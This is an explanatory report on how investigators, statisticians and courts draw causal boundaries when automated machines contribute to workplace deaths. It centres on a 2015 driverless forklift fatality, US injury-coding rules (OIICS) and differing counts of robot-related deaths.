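# Causal Boundaries in Classifying Harms from Automated Systems

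## What it means to say that a machine caused a harm

When a robot, a driver-assistance system or a chatbot contributes to an injury or a death, people and surroundings nearly always contribute too. Statisticians, crash investigators, incident database editors and juries each have their own rules for deciding which of these factors count as causes. Such a rule is a causal boundary. Where it is drawn affects estimates of how much harm automated systems do, because the same death can be attributed to a machine in one set of figures and to a worker in another.

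### A death at a bottling plant

On 9 December 2015, a 45-year-old warehouse dock coordinator died beneath the forks of a driverless forklift at a water bottling plant in Washington State. He had worked there for about a year. These facts come from *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2018), a narrative by the state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) program, which investigates workplace deaths to prevent similar ones.

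The plant moved its pallets with laser-guided vehicles, forklifts that navigate using onboard lasers and reflectors around the building. When something entered a vehicle's detection field, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. It then resumed its task immediately, unless the worker had first pressed the emergency stop, as the manufacturer's manual required. Pressing the emergency stop kept the vehicle still until someone reset it by hand.

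Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and employees said these "stringers" frequently set off the alarms. On the day of the death, an alarm sounded. Shortly afterwards, a colleague heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw the man slumped over one of the vehicles. The vehicle started to move again before the colleague reached it and hit the emergency stop. Investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, to pull a stringer away without pressing the emergency stop. In their reconstruction, the vehicle resumed once the stringer was gone, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

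| Link in the chain | What happened | What might have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | A strip of pallet wrap hung from the forks into the detection field | Wrap that did not tear |
| The worker's act | He reached under the raised forks without pressing the emergency stop | Pressing it, or using a long tool |
| Restart | The vehicle resumed by itself once the field was clear | A design that needs a manual reset after every alarm |
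| Sensor field | The field did not cover the place where he was bending or kneeling | A design with a sensor beneath the forks |
| Employer's procedures | Workers could go under the forks of a vehicle that was still in automatic mode | Written rules, training and spot checks |

The employer's role is the hardest to determine. A state rule already required employers to keep workers from going under the raised part of any powered industrial truck, and a sticker on the vehicle prohibited working there. After the death, the company trained its staff to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstacle and to cut stringers away with a long-handled tool, according to a slideshow from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. The investigators also advised employers in general to include the manufacturer's safety requirements in their procedures. This suggests, but does not prove,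 that the plant's procedures were inadequate.

### But-for causes

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act or event is a but-for cause of a harm if the victim would not have suffered the harm without it. Every row of the table probably passes, as do many conditions that nobody would list there, such as the man's being on shift that day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of the Spanish Armada, whose defeat probably required both oxygen in the air over England and the obesity of Henry VIII. By this test, "the machine caused the death" and "the worker caused the death" are both true.

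To ask whether the man would have lived but for the automation, one must also imagine something in its place, and the test does not specify what. If the substitute is a driverless forklift that waits for a manual reset, he very likely would have lived. If it is a forklift with a driver, the answer is less certain, since a driver who cannot see a kneeling colleague can lower the forks on him too. A similar death occurred in the same state that year, when a building contractor slipped and fell behind an excavator and its operator, who did not see him, backed over him. The *2015 Washington State Work-Related Fatalities Report* (2016), an annual tally by the same department, records the case. Two careful people can therefore agree on every fact of the forklift death but disagree about whether automation caused it, because they have different substitutes in mind.

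In other cases the but-for test identifies too few causes. Two fires start separately, merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have destroyed it. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Courts reject that result. Philosophers call the situation overdetermination, and one well-known repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a fire is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough to destroy the house but would not have been enough without that fire. Each fire meets this condition, so both count as causes.

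Machines with several safety parts can produce the same puzzle. A robot might be able to stop only if its sensor and brake both work. Suppose one mechanic neglects the sensor, another neglects the brake, and the robot injures someone. Repairing only one part would not have prevented the injury, so neither mechanic's neglect is a but-for cause of it. Courts are less settled on such overlapping failures to act than on fires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anglo-American courts mostly, but not always, deny liability in these cases.

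### Choosing "the cause"

Injury records usually name only one or a few of the conditions necessary for an injury and treat the rest as background. Philosophers call this causal selection, and the classic statement of the problem is John Stuart Mill's *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of its conditions. When a man slips on a ladder and dies, people name the slip and leave out his weight, though both were necessary for the fall. Mill wrote of the "capricious manner" in which people pick one condition as the cause, and he thought they could pick almost any condition, depending on the purpose of the conversation.

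One of Mill's examples closely resembles the forklift case. An army suffers a surprise attack, and people say it happened because the sentinel was off his post. Mill argued that they mean only that the attack would not have been a surprise if he had been on duty. His absence did not create the enemy. The failures to press the emergency stop and to hold a training session are absences of the same kind. To call either one the cause is to claim that someone should have pressed the stop or held the session.

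Later descriptions of the forklift death select different causes. The state's annual tally describes it in one line: "A mechanic at a bottling plant was struck by an automated forklift." (This is almost certainly the same man, despite the different job title, because the tally has only one death in bottled water manufacturing that year.) Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported that the man "had failed to cut power to the machine" when he went after the strip of plastic. The tally presents the machine as the agent and mentions no human error, while the Claims Journal report focuses on a human error and gets it slightly wrong, since the manual called for an emergency stop. Neither mentions the employer's procedures as a cause.

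The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, in a 1959 book also called *Causation in the Law*, argued that the choice is less capricious than Mill claimed. As Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy, and that courts adopt it from everyday thought. On their view, a necessary condition can be a cause only if it is a free, informed and voluntary human act or an abnormal event. If another such act or event comes later in the chain, it becomes the cause and the earlier ones become background conditions. There is some evidence that people do think this way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, compared the theory with recent experimental psychology and found both of its main principles, abnormality and choice, well founded.

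Applied to the bottling plant, the theory narrows the possible causes, but whoever fills in the form still has to choose a norm for judging what was abnormal. The worker's reaching under the forks seems to stand out, because torn plastic was routine there and the vehicle restarted as it ordinarily did. But the act has to be informed as well as voluntary, and the investigators' account does not establish whether he knew the vehicle would restart by itself. If he didn't know, he did not choose to run that risk. Skipping the emergency stop was abnormal by the standard of the manual, but it may not have been by the habits of the warehouse; the investigators did not report how often other workers skipped it. By the standard of what a safe machine ought to do, the abnormal event was the vehicle lowering its forks onto a person.

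The strip of plastic and the automatic restart were necessary to the death, and the colour of the vehicle's paint was not, whatever anyone's purpose in asking. Purpose matters afterwards, when someone singles out one of the necessary conditions as the cause. Some lawyers have drawn a more radical conclusion that goes too far for this case. Wex Malone, for example, argued in 1956 that calling something "the cause" of a harm is only another way of saying that it is responsible.

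The terms "proximate cause" and "contributing factor" also recur in the records. A proximate cause is a but-for cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability. Lawyers also discuss this idea as "scope of liability", and scholars dispute whether the closeness is a matter of fact or of policy. A contributing factor is a condition that the recorder says helped produce the harm but does not name as the main cause.

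### Four decisions in every record

People who keep records of harm usually settle questions of causation in advance, rather than arguing each case, through four decisions that they may write into a coding manual or leave to habit.

The first question is whether to count an event at all, and the test for this is the admission rule. Washington's annual tally counts deaths from sudden injury at work, including homicides and suicides, but excludes most heart attacks and all diseases from long exposure. It uses the date of the incident, while the federal Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries uses the date of death, so a worker hurt in December who dies in January can be counted in different years. A count of harms by robots also needs a test for whether a robot was involved. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched federal death records for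 words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then read each match. His test was broad enough to include a worker whom a robot arm knocked into a second machine, even if the second machine killed him, and a worker who fell from a height while servicing a robot, even if the robot never moved.

Someone also has to decide where the system ends. In a factory, it could be just the robot arm, or it could include the controller that commands the arm, or even the work of the integrator (the firm that installs and programs a robot for a particular site) or the operator. At the bottling plant, the vehicle navigated by reflectors fixed around the building, so even the vehicle was not quite self-contained. The worker's place is also unclear, because after an alarm the vehicle could not continue until a person cleared the obstacle, which made that person a regular part of its working cycle. If the system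 is only the vehicle, he interfered with it from outside, but if it includes the routine for clearing obstacles, the system put its own attendant under falling forks when he missed a step in that routine.

Once an event is admitted, it gets an attribution label, which assigns it to a machine, a person, the surroundings or several of these, and somebody has to decide whether to allow more than one label. The Washington tally allows one "incident type" for each death. Its forklift entry reads "struck by", and the tally has a category for deaths by a striking object, but officials filed this death under "Machine", along with seven others. The eight also include the death of the contractor, who was backed over by an excavator with a person at its controls, and a death involving a riding mower that rolled over when a river bank gave way. "Machine" in this tally means that equipment did the physical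 damage. The label doesn't show whether the equipment was acting on its own, so anyone who used the eight deaths to measure automation would be badly wrong. Officials assigned the label within eight weeks of the forklift death. The FACE investigators published far more detail more than two years later, but noted that their account was preliminary and made no final determination of the cause.

Totals depend on what counts as one event. The 58 "fatal incidents" in the tally for 2015 are really deaths, since three of them are firefighters who died in a single crash. Someone who wanted to know how often vehicles crash would count that crash once. A study of the forklift's control system might count two events in one death, because the forklift moved once when it crushed the man and again while he lay across it.

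### Why the answers differ

The right answer to each of these decisions depends on the use. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, describe the investigations as a search for the factors that contribute to deaths, so that others can prevent similar ones. For that purpose, a long list of contributing factors is better than a single label, and fault hardly matters. It also makes sense to include cases in which nobody died and the automation was slight. The same investigators wrote up two workers injured by remote-controlled demolition machines, one of them after he bumped the remote control against the machine. Even investigations aimed at prevention, however, can limit which causes they address. The Washington investigators addressed every recommendation about the forklift to employers. They did not ask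 a manufacturer to change the automatic restart or extend the sensor field, although either change might have saved the man.

Researchers who count deaths across years and industries want definitions that stay the same. Giving each death one label keeps the categories from overlapping, so their counts add up to the 58 deaths. If a coder could label the forklift death both "machine" and "human error", the counts would add up to more than the number of dead, and a rise in any category would be harder to interpret. But a single label leaves the rest of the causal chain out of the table. Layne had to go back to the written narratives because the standard injury codes did not separate robots from other equipment, and because "robot" has no unambiguous definition.

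A forklift cannot pay compensation, so a court has to look to its maker, its owner or the injured man himself. How the court chooses among them depends on the purpose of the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one view, that injury law exists to make those who wrongfully cause harm repair it, which requires the court to find out who caused it. Many legal economists see the law as a way to give people incentives to take worthwhile precautions. They would put the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, whether or not that party caused it. At the bottling plant, that might be the manufacturer, if a compulsory manual reset costs less than years of training and spot checks, or the employer, if a long-handled cutting tool would have been enough.

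## How US workplace injury records name the source of an injury

The standard injury codes that were too coarse for Layne's count of robot deaths come from the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), the US code book for describing how workers get hurt. Its lists of things that can injure a worker include bees and forklift tines, and coders follow fixed rules to choose among them. These rules affect how often automation appears in the records at least as much as the lists do, because a robot can set off an accident without being recorded as the source of the injury.

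### Who collects the reports and who codes them

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety law and investigates accidents. Since 1 January 2015 it has also required employers to report every work-related amputation, in-patient hospitalisation and loss of an eye. OSHA's public database, *Severe Injury Reports*, lists these cases with their OIICS codes, but only for workplaces under federal jurisdiction. The National Safety Council, in *OSHA Severe Injury Reports*, counts 9,034 cases for 2024, down from a peak of 11,156 in 2018, and cautions that they do not represent the country as a whole. The database does not cover the forklift death at the bottling plant, because the reporting categories are for injuries short of death and because Washington enforces safety law under its own state plan.

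The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a separate agency in the same federal department, counts injuries and has no enforcement role. It created OIICS in 1992 and still owns it. BLS uses the codes in two of its own programs. The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses estimates nonfatal injuries from a sample of employers, and the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries is meant to include every death.

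BLS has overhauled the code book twice. Version 2.01 covers data for 2011 to 2022, and version 3 covers data from 2023 on. BLS's *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* marks 2011 and 2023 as breaks in series, so figures from before and after each break are not comparable. If a category grows between 2022 and 2023, the cause may be a new definition rather than a more dangerous workplace. BLS also issues small yearly updates to version 3, such as 3.01 in October 2023, but does not plan to change code titles or numbers in them.

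OSHA has a second and much larger source of cases, the individual injury records that some workplaces with 100 or more employees submit online. According to OSHA's *ITA Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026), BLS runs its coding software over six free-text fields in each record and assigns codes from OIICS version 2.01, which BLS no longer uses for its own new data. A full OIICS code has up to four digits, but OSHA's records include only two-digit codes, and only those that have finer codes beneath them. Of the 289 two-digit codes, 203 meet this condition, and the field is left blank for the other 86. Code 48, for instance, covers loose vehicle parts, so a runaway tyre and a broken forklift tine get the same two-digit code. Anyone searching these records for robots has to use the employer's written descriptions.

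The severe injury database also seems to use the old version. *OSHA Severe Injury Reports* (Chew, 2025) describes an extract from January 2015 to September 2023 and gives its code book as version 2.01.

### The event comes first

Under version 2.01, a coder starts with the "event or exposure", meaning the manner in which the injury came about. The choice matters because each type of event has its own rules for picking the source. Often more than one event fits, and CDC's *Coding Selection Rules*, a guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sets out the order of precedence that decides between them:

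1. Violence and other injuries by persons or animals
2. Transportation incidents
3. Fires and explosions
4. Falls, slips and trips
5. Exposure to harmful substances or environments
6. Contact with objects or equipment
7. Overexertion and bodily reaction

The coder takes whichever comes first on the list. (An eighth category is for events that nobody can classify.)

Most people would look for robot injuries under contact with objects or equipment, which is sixth in the order of precedence. If a robot arm knocks a worker off a platform and he breaks his back in the fall, the coder has to record a fall, because falls rank higher. BLS later acknowledged that this ordering lost information about contacts, and version 3 has combined codes for falls from a height that result from a contact or lead to one.

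Vehicles are second on the list. When a vehicle hits a worker on foot, the event usually counts as a transportation incident, even on private ground away from roads. In 2019 BLS counted 54 workers on foot who died when a vehicle backed into them in such areas. If a driverless vehicle runs someone over in a warehouse, the statistics therefore group the event with lorry crashes, while they group a death caused by a robot arm in the same warehouse with machinery accidents.

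### Naming the source

After classifying the event, the coder names a source and, if there is one, a secondary source. BLS's *Source and Secondary Source of Injury or Illness* (2012), a chapter of the version 2.01 manual, defines both according to the type of event. For contact with objects, the source is the object that directly injured the worker, and the secondary source is whatever contributed to the contact. If a box falls from a forklift onto a worker, the box is the source and the forklift is the secondary source. If the box hits the worker while it is still on the forklift, the forklift is the source, because a vehicle's load counts as part of the vehicle.

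The same logic applies to robots. If a box slips from a robot's gripper and injures someone, the box is the source of the injury and the robot can only be the secondary source, even if a software fault made the gripper let go. If a driverless forklift strikes someone with the box it is carrying, the forklift is the source. The source is less clear when a fixed robot arm swings a box into someone, because the rule about loads mentions only vehicles.

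Similarly, if an attached part of a machine injures someone, the coder generally names the whole machine, but if the part has come loose, the coder names the part. The manual's code descriptions list forklift tines among the loose parts that can be sources (BLS, 2012). The forklift is therefore the source when its attached tines come down on a worker, unless a tine snaps off and lands on him, in which case the source is the tine.

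When an accident involves several objects in quick succession and it is unclear which one caused the injury, the coder chooses a moving object over a stationary one. If all of them were moving or all were stationary, the coder chooses the last one the worker touched. In one case from Layne's study, a robot arm knocked a worker into a second machine. The second machine is the source if it clearly killed him. If the evidence is unclear, the source is the robot arm if the second machine was stationary, or the second machine if it was moving.

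When several objects contributed to an injury, the coder uses a "multiple" code if one exists. If none exists and the objects belong to different divisions of the code book, the coder enters "Other sources". An injury caused jointly by a robot and a chemical could therefore be recorded without naming either as the source. Drug deaths illustrate how much such rules can affect counts. Stempak reports in *Fewer Workers Died on the Job in 2023* that opioids were the primary source of 162 workplace deaths that year and contributed to another 144 in which the source was multiple drugs. Including the second group raises the count of opioid deaths by 89%.

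In these rules, the word "directly" refers more to touch than to energy. If a worker holds a ladder against a power line and the current kills him, the ladder is the source and the power line is the secondary source. In a crash, the source is the vehicle the worker was in, regardless of who was at fault. If a driverless car runs a red light and hits a van, injuring the courier inside, the source of his injury is the van.

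A person is recorded as the source of an injury mainly in cases of violence. If a robber shoots a shop clerk, the robber is the source and the handgun is the secondary source. Because violence comes first in the order of precedence, the same should hold for an attacker who uses a machine. A worker who deliberately drives a forklift at a colleague would be the source, and the forklift, as the weapon, would be the secondary source. If he hits the colleague by accident, the forklift is the source and he is recorded as neither, even though the forklift moved in the same way. Coders assume that the ordinary actions of workers and their colleagues are accidental unless the record suggests otherwise. Version 2.01 also grouped some unintentional injuries by other people with violence, but version 3 moved those into contact incidents.

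Coders name weather as the source of an injury only when there is no other candidate, as when an earthquake injures someone and the record mentions no falling object. If a worker crashes in a rainstorm, the source is the vehicle. The secondary source can be the rain if the vehicle hit nothing, but in a collision it is the other vehicle or object. If heavy rain blinded the sensors of a driverless lorry and it hit a parked car, injuring a worker on board, the record would list the lorry as the source and the car as the secondary source, but not mention the rain in either field.

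The table applies the version 2.01 rules to some invented accidents.

| Accident | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm strikes a worker, who stays on his feet | Contact | Robot | None |
| A robot arm drops a box on a worker | Contact | Box | Robot |
| A robot arm knocks a worker off a platform | Fall | Platform | Robot |
| A driverless car hits a van and injures the courier in it | Transportation | Van | Driverless car |
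| A robot catches fire, the warehouse burns and a firefighter suffers burns | Fire | Warehouse | Robot |
| A worker uses a remote-controlled machine to attack a colleague | Violence | The attacker | The machine |

A researcher who counted sources alone would find a robot only in the first row. Adding secondary sources would capture the others, but it would also bring in the attack, where the automation played no part of its own. The secondary source is also limited to one entry, so when several things contributed, the coder prefers powered objects to unpowered ones, moving objects to still ones, and active contributors to passive ones. These rules tend to favor recording robots. For example, the coder would choose a robot over a wet floor or a badly placed crate.

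Version 2.01 has no obvious code for a worker's mistake. The codes for the injured worker cover bodily conditions such as fainting, strain from the body's own motion or position, and suicide or other deliberate self-injury. None of them fits a worker who forgets to press an emergency stop. OIICS source data from those years therefore cannot show what share of injuries came from human error, and a large number of injuries with machines listed as the source is not evidence that the machines were to blame.

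### A code for robotic failure

BLS wrote version 3 after collecting more than 400 comments on the old code book. According to its list of major changes, the source is still the person or item that most directly harmed the worker. BLS changed the secondary source more, aiming to capture contributing factors consistently, including failed safety measures, environmental conditions and specific machine parts.

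To make room for these, BLS rebuilt Division 9 of the source codes. The division runs from what the worker was wearing, through safety equipment and procedures, to the weather. BLS based the safety codes on the "hierarchy of controls", a standard ranking of protective measures that puts physical safeguards such as guards and fences above rules and training, and protective clothing last. Group 93 contains safety controls other than protective equipment. One of its new entries is "Autonomous or robotic system failure", so that code begins with 93. The group also includes engineering controls (the physical safeguards), hazard signs, and safety practices.

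This is the closest that the list of changes comes to a label for harm by an automated system, but people can easily overestimate what it can find. If a robot arm moves exactly as programmed and breaks the wrist of a worker who has stepped within its reach, the robot is the source because it struck the worker. The coder might choose a missing fence or a safety procedure that nobody followed as the secondary source. A search for robotic failures would probably miss the injury because the robot did not malfunction.

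Such a search could also find accidents in which a robot touched nobody. If an automatic controller fails to stop a conveyor and the conveyor crushes someone's hand, the conveyor is the source and the controller's failure is a natural choice for the secondary source. The number of cases under the new code is therefore closer to a measure of malfunctions than of robots.

"Failure" could arguably be read more widely. BLS describes the redesigned division as a way to capture safety equipment or interventions that "failed to protect in a harmful incident". A sensor can work perfectly and still fail to protect a person outside its field. On that reading, a robot could fail by being badly designed for the people around it, and many injuries from machines that worked as intended would qualify. The entry's place among safety controls supports this reading, but its title counts against it, because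 a coder who learns that a machine worked as intended seems unlikely to look under "failure". Unless coders all read the word the same way, the count will partly depend on how each coder interprets it.

The event codes may offer a better route, because version 3 distinguishes contact injuries during normal machine operation from those during maintenance or malfunction. A researcher could find injuries in which nothing broke by searching for "normal operation" events with a robot as the source. But this works only if the source codes separate robots from other machines. BLS's list of changes mentions a new group for flying machines, which covers drones, but no group for industrial robots, although finer codes can exist below the group level. BLS's *Request for Comment* (2020), on an earlier draft, gives self-driving vehicles as an example of the technologies that prompted new codes.

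The headline tables are too coarse to show whether automated equipment was involved in a death. BLS's *Fatal occupational injuries by worker characteristics and event or exposure* divides the 5,070 deaths of 2024 by event, including 1,937 in transportation, 844 in falls and 756 in contact incidents. An automated machine could have played a part in deaths in any of those groups. Summaries by type of equipment have a similar limit. Occupational Health & Safety (2025), a trade magazine, reports from BLS data that forklifts and similar trucks were linked to 67 deaths in 2023 and that another 53 workers died after being caught in running machinery, but neither figure separates automated equipment from the rest.

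The break in series also affects the contact figure. Version 3 moved injuries by animals, and unintentional injuries by other people, from the old violence division to contact incidents. A fatal kick from a horse, for example, now counts as a contact death. Anyone who compares contact deaths before and after 2023 and attributes the whole increase to machinery would wrongly include these reclassified deaths.

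### Software that assigns the codes

A coder has to know what happened to apply any of these rules, but for most nonfatal injuries the coder has only a few lines from an employer. According to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the codes for source and secondary source both come mainly from the answer to one question on OSHA's forms, "What object or substance directly harmed the employee?" An employer can correctly answer "forklift" without saying whether the forklift had a driver. And because the question asks what harmed the employee directly, an employer whose worker was hit by a falling box has little reason to mention the robot that dropped it.

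People once coded all of these answers by hand. ISHN's *Artificial intelligence crowdsourcing competition for injury surveillance*, an article in a safety trade magazine, describes that work as expensive, slow and full of errors. BLS began using machine learning for the 2014 survey, training a program on narratives that people had already coded to learn which words went with which codes. The program assigns a code only when its confidence passes a set threshold, and people code the rest. BLS started with a fairly simple statistical model, moved to neural networks for the 2018 survey, and since 2021 has used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

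The software soon took over most of the work. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the share of each type of code that the program assigned in the survey of nonfatal injuries:

| Survey year | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14% | 25% | 0% |
| 2018 | 59% | 74% | 0% |
| 2019 | 73% | 71% | 91% |
| 2020 | 66% | 50% | 73% |
| 2022 | 93% | 92% | 94% |
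| 2023 | 81% | 84% | 79% |

These percentages show how often the program's confidence was high enough for it to assign a code, not how often the code was correct. The percentage dropped in 2020 because BLS had people code every case that mentioned covid. It dropped in 2023 because BLS had to translate its old training examples into the new codes in version 3, and some did not translate cleanly.

That translation is a particular problem for the robotic failure code. BLS lists the code as new, so coders working under version 2.01 could not assign it and would have given a case involving a faulty robot some other secondary source or none. Unless someone relabelled those cases, the program started with few or no examples to train on. It may have passed such cases to people, as the confidence threshold is meant to ensure, or it may have assigned them a more familiar code with confidence above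 the threshold.

Even high overall accuracy would not rule out the second possibility. Robot injuries are a very small part of the survey, so a program that never assigned the robotic failure code could still get nearly everything else right. A useful test would check how the program coded narratives that people had already identified as involving robots.

In its 2020 request for comment, BLS said that its census of deaths often has highly detailed information, while its injury survey often receives limited information. The code for robotic failure is therefore likely to be more informative for deaths than for injuries, which are far more numerous.

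### The forklift death in both versions

The death at the bottling plant happened in 2015, so version 2.01 applied. The coder must first choose the event, and that choice is debatable. The coder could classify the death as contact with equipment, because the forks came down, or as a transportation incident, because a vehicle struck a worker on foot. The transportation category takes precedence where both apply. The vehicle also moved later, while the man lay across it, which makes the second choice more tempting.

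The choice changes which national total the death is counted in, but not the source. Under the transportation rule, the source is the vehicle that struck him. Under the contact rule, it is the object that directly injured him, which is the whole forklift because the forks were still attached. The wheel cover the forks crushed him against is part of the same vehicle, so it does not need its own entry.

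The strip of plastic wrap is the best candidate for the secondary source, because it contributed to the contact by stopping the vehicle and drawing him under the forks. A coder who had only the state tally's one-line description, which does not mention the plastic, would have left the field blank. Neither the missed emergency stop nor the lack of a sensor beneath the forks has a code. The finished record would probably read "forklift" and "plastic", which would describe a death under a forklift with a driver equally well. Washington's FACE investigators, who could choose their own headings, filed their narrative under "Automation/Robot", with "Crush" as the type of event.

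If the same death happened today, version 3 would give the coder more options. The source would still be the forklift. If the coder classified the event as a contact, they would also have to decide whether the man died during normal operation or during maintenance or malfunction. He was clearing debris, which sounds like maintenance but was also a routine part of running the vehicle. The secondary source would be even harder to choose, because at least five entries could apply.

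| Possible secondary source | Reason to choose it | Where it directs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic wrap | It blocked the sensors and he went to remove it | Packaging |
| Forks | Version 3 accepts specific machine parts | The equipment |
| Engineering controls | The sensor field did not cover him | The manufacturer's design |
| Autonomous or robotic system failure | The vehicle resumed with a person under its forks | The automation |
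| Safety practices | He did not press the emergency stop, and procedures may have been weak | The worker and the employer |

Version 3 thus has an entry for almost every link in the chain of events, but the coder can enter only one as the secondary source. The robotic failure code fits only if "failure" is read widely, since the vehicle seems to have worked as designed. A coder who read the word narrowly would reject that code and probably choose between the sensor field and the missed emergency stop. The sensor field points to the manufacturer, and the missed stop points to the man who died or his employer. With either choice, the death would not appear in a search for robotic failures.

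## How many workers robots have killed or injured

Older versions of OIICS had no category exclusively for robots, so researchers had to count robot injuries by searching the written descriptions of accidents. Such searches have found 41 deaths in the United States in 26 years, 77 severe accidents in eight years, and 1,076 compensation claims in Ohio in 20 years. These totals depend heavily on which words the researchers searched for and how involved a robot had to be for them to count an accident.

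### Searching for the word "robot"

The codes alone could not identify every accident involving a robot. Version 2.01, for example, grouped surgical robots with many other kinds of medical equipment under code 3729. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency for workplace safety research, therefore searched the narratives in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries for 1992 to 2017.

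He searched for "robot", "cobot" (a robot meant to work alongside people), "autonomous", "laser guided", "driverless", "self-driven", "bionic", "exoskeleton", and the abbreviations AGV and LGV, for vehicles that steer themselves. He also searched for "lifting arm" together with "injection molding", "stamp press", "palletizer" or "die cast". He did not search for brand names, because the census narratives do not include them. The word "robot" appeared in the records of 36 of the 41 deaths in his final count, so the other terms added only five.

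Layne then read every match. He dropped a case if the narrative mentioned robots only as part of the dead worker's usual duties. His rule was otherwise broad, and a death could count even if the robot had not inflicted the fatal injury or had not moved at all.

A keyword search can return accidents that have little to do with robots, so each match has to be read. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include 20 cases from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal. One of the nine is titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes", and only three of the titles name a robot. Others refer to machine rollers or a die. Robots may have contributed to some of those deaths, but a count of nine robot deaths from this list would be too high by at least one.

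Layne thought that his search had probably missed cases too, and suggested "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) as terms that might have found more. It would have missed the death at the bottling plant if the census narrative used only the wording of Washington's annual tally, which listed the vehicle as "an automated forklift", because "automated" was not one of his terms. A fuller narrative might have included "laser guided" or "driverless", which would have matched. Layne describes the death in his introduction but does not say whether it is among the 41. It could be, since four of them involved robotic forklifts.

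Even the small collection of deaths that FACE investigators have written up is hard to search. Claims Journal reported in 2019 that the FACE database had only two robot deaths besides the one at the bottling plant, from 1984 and 2001. Layne cites another, from a 1999 Nebraska report, in which someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker. Washington's investigators look for new cases through field inspectors' reports and keyword searches of the state's injury data, according to Schoonover and colleagues, who wanted a standard classification to make this easier.

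### Forty-one deaths under different rules

Most of the deaths Layne found were in factories, and 34 of the 41 involved robots fixed in one place. Coders had assigned the deaths to many different sources. After Layne converted the older records to version 2.01, the source was machinery in 29 deaths, a vehicle in seven and something else in five. Within machinery, the largest group was metal, woodworking and special material machinery, with 13 deaths. The most common detailed code was a catch-all for product assembly machines, with nine. A researcher who searched only the machinery codes would therefore have missed 12 of the 41 deaths, and would have had to separate the other 29 from all other deaths involving machinery.

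Layne read the narratives a second time to record what the robot was doing. In 32 deaths, the narrative described direct contact between the worker and a robot moving under its own power. In 24, it mentioned that someone was maintaining the robot at the time. These details allow us to count the deaths again under narrower rules.

| Rule for counting a death | Deaths |
|---|---|
| A robot was part of the accident | 41 |
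| A robot touched the worker while moving under its own power | 32 |
| The narrative does not mention maintenance | 17 |
| A robot touched the worker while moving under its own power, and the narrative does not mention maintenance | 8 to 17 |

The last row is a range because Layne did not publish how many deaths met both conditions. Between eight and 17 of the 32 contact deaths were not among the 24 maintenance deaths. Depending on the rule, the same records give a total of 41 deaths or no more than 17.

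"Maintenance" here includes some very ordinary work, though someone measuring how dangerous robots are in normal production might reasonably leave it out. Of the 17 narratives that described the type of maintenance, 12 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The man at the bottling plant was removing plastic from a vehicle's detection field, so his death would probably be counted under the contact rule but excluded under the maintenance rule.

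Excluding deaths during maintenance also leaves out many of the situations in which a traditional industrial robot could hurt anyone. Such a robot works inside a cage, and people mostly come within its reach when they program, test or repair it. OSHA notes that many robot accidents happen during this kind of non-routine work.

The figure of 17 is also an upper limit, because a narrative may omit maintenance that took place. Maintenance appears in the narratives for eight of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. Layne suggests that part of the difference may come from better records, since BLS greatly expanded the space for narratives from 2011. If the later proportion had held throughout, about 30 of the 41 deaths would have involved maintenance, leaving about 11 that did not.

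An older study, by Jiang and Gainer (1987), classified 32 robot accidents by the worker's job instead of the task. Line workers were the victims in 23 cases, maintenance workers in six and programmers in three, according to the summary in *Robotics in the Workplace* (Hearl, Murashov and colleagues, 2021). These figures may understate the share of accidents that happened during maintenance, because a line worker killed while clearing a jam would count as a line worker in this study but as a maintenance death in the study that classified by task.

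Jiang and Gainer also assigned causes, attributing 20 of the 32 incidents to poor workplace design and 13 to human error. Those figures add up to 33, so at least one incident had both labels. Hearl and colleagues conclude that most of the injuries did not come from sensor or engineering failures. All 32 incidents involved a robot, but a count restricted to malfunctioning robots would have left out most of them.

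### The earlier figure of 61

When NIOSH announced a new research centre for workplace robotics in October 2017, it said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. ISHN's *Man v. machine* (2017) reported that the figure came from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which Layne also used. Layne's count covers two more years but has 20 fewer deaths, so it must exclude at least 20 of the 61 cases, or nearly a third.

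NIOSH does not seem to have published a reason for the change, and Layne's paper does not mention the earlier figure of 61. An agency plan from the years between the two counts promised an article that would estimate robot deaths while "noting challenges" in identifying robot injuries, which suggests that NIOSH knew the cases were hard to identify. The first count may have used different search terms or a wider definition of a robot, perhaps one that included other automated machinery. It may also have included keyword matches that Layne rejected after reading them. This alone could easily account for the whole difference, since researchers in Ohio later discarded more than half of their keyword matches after reading them.

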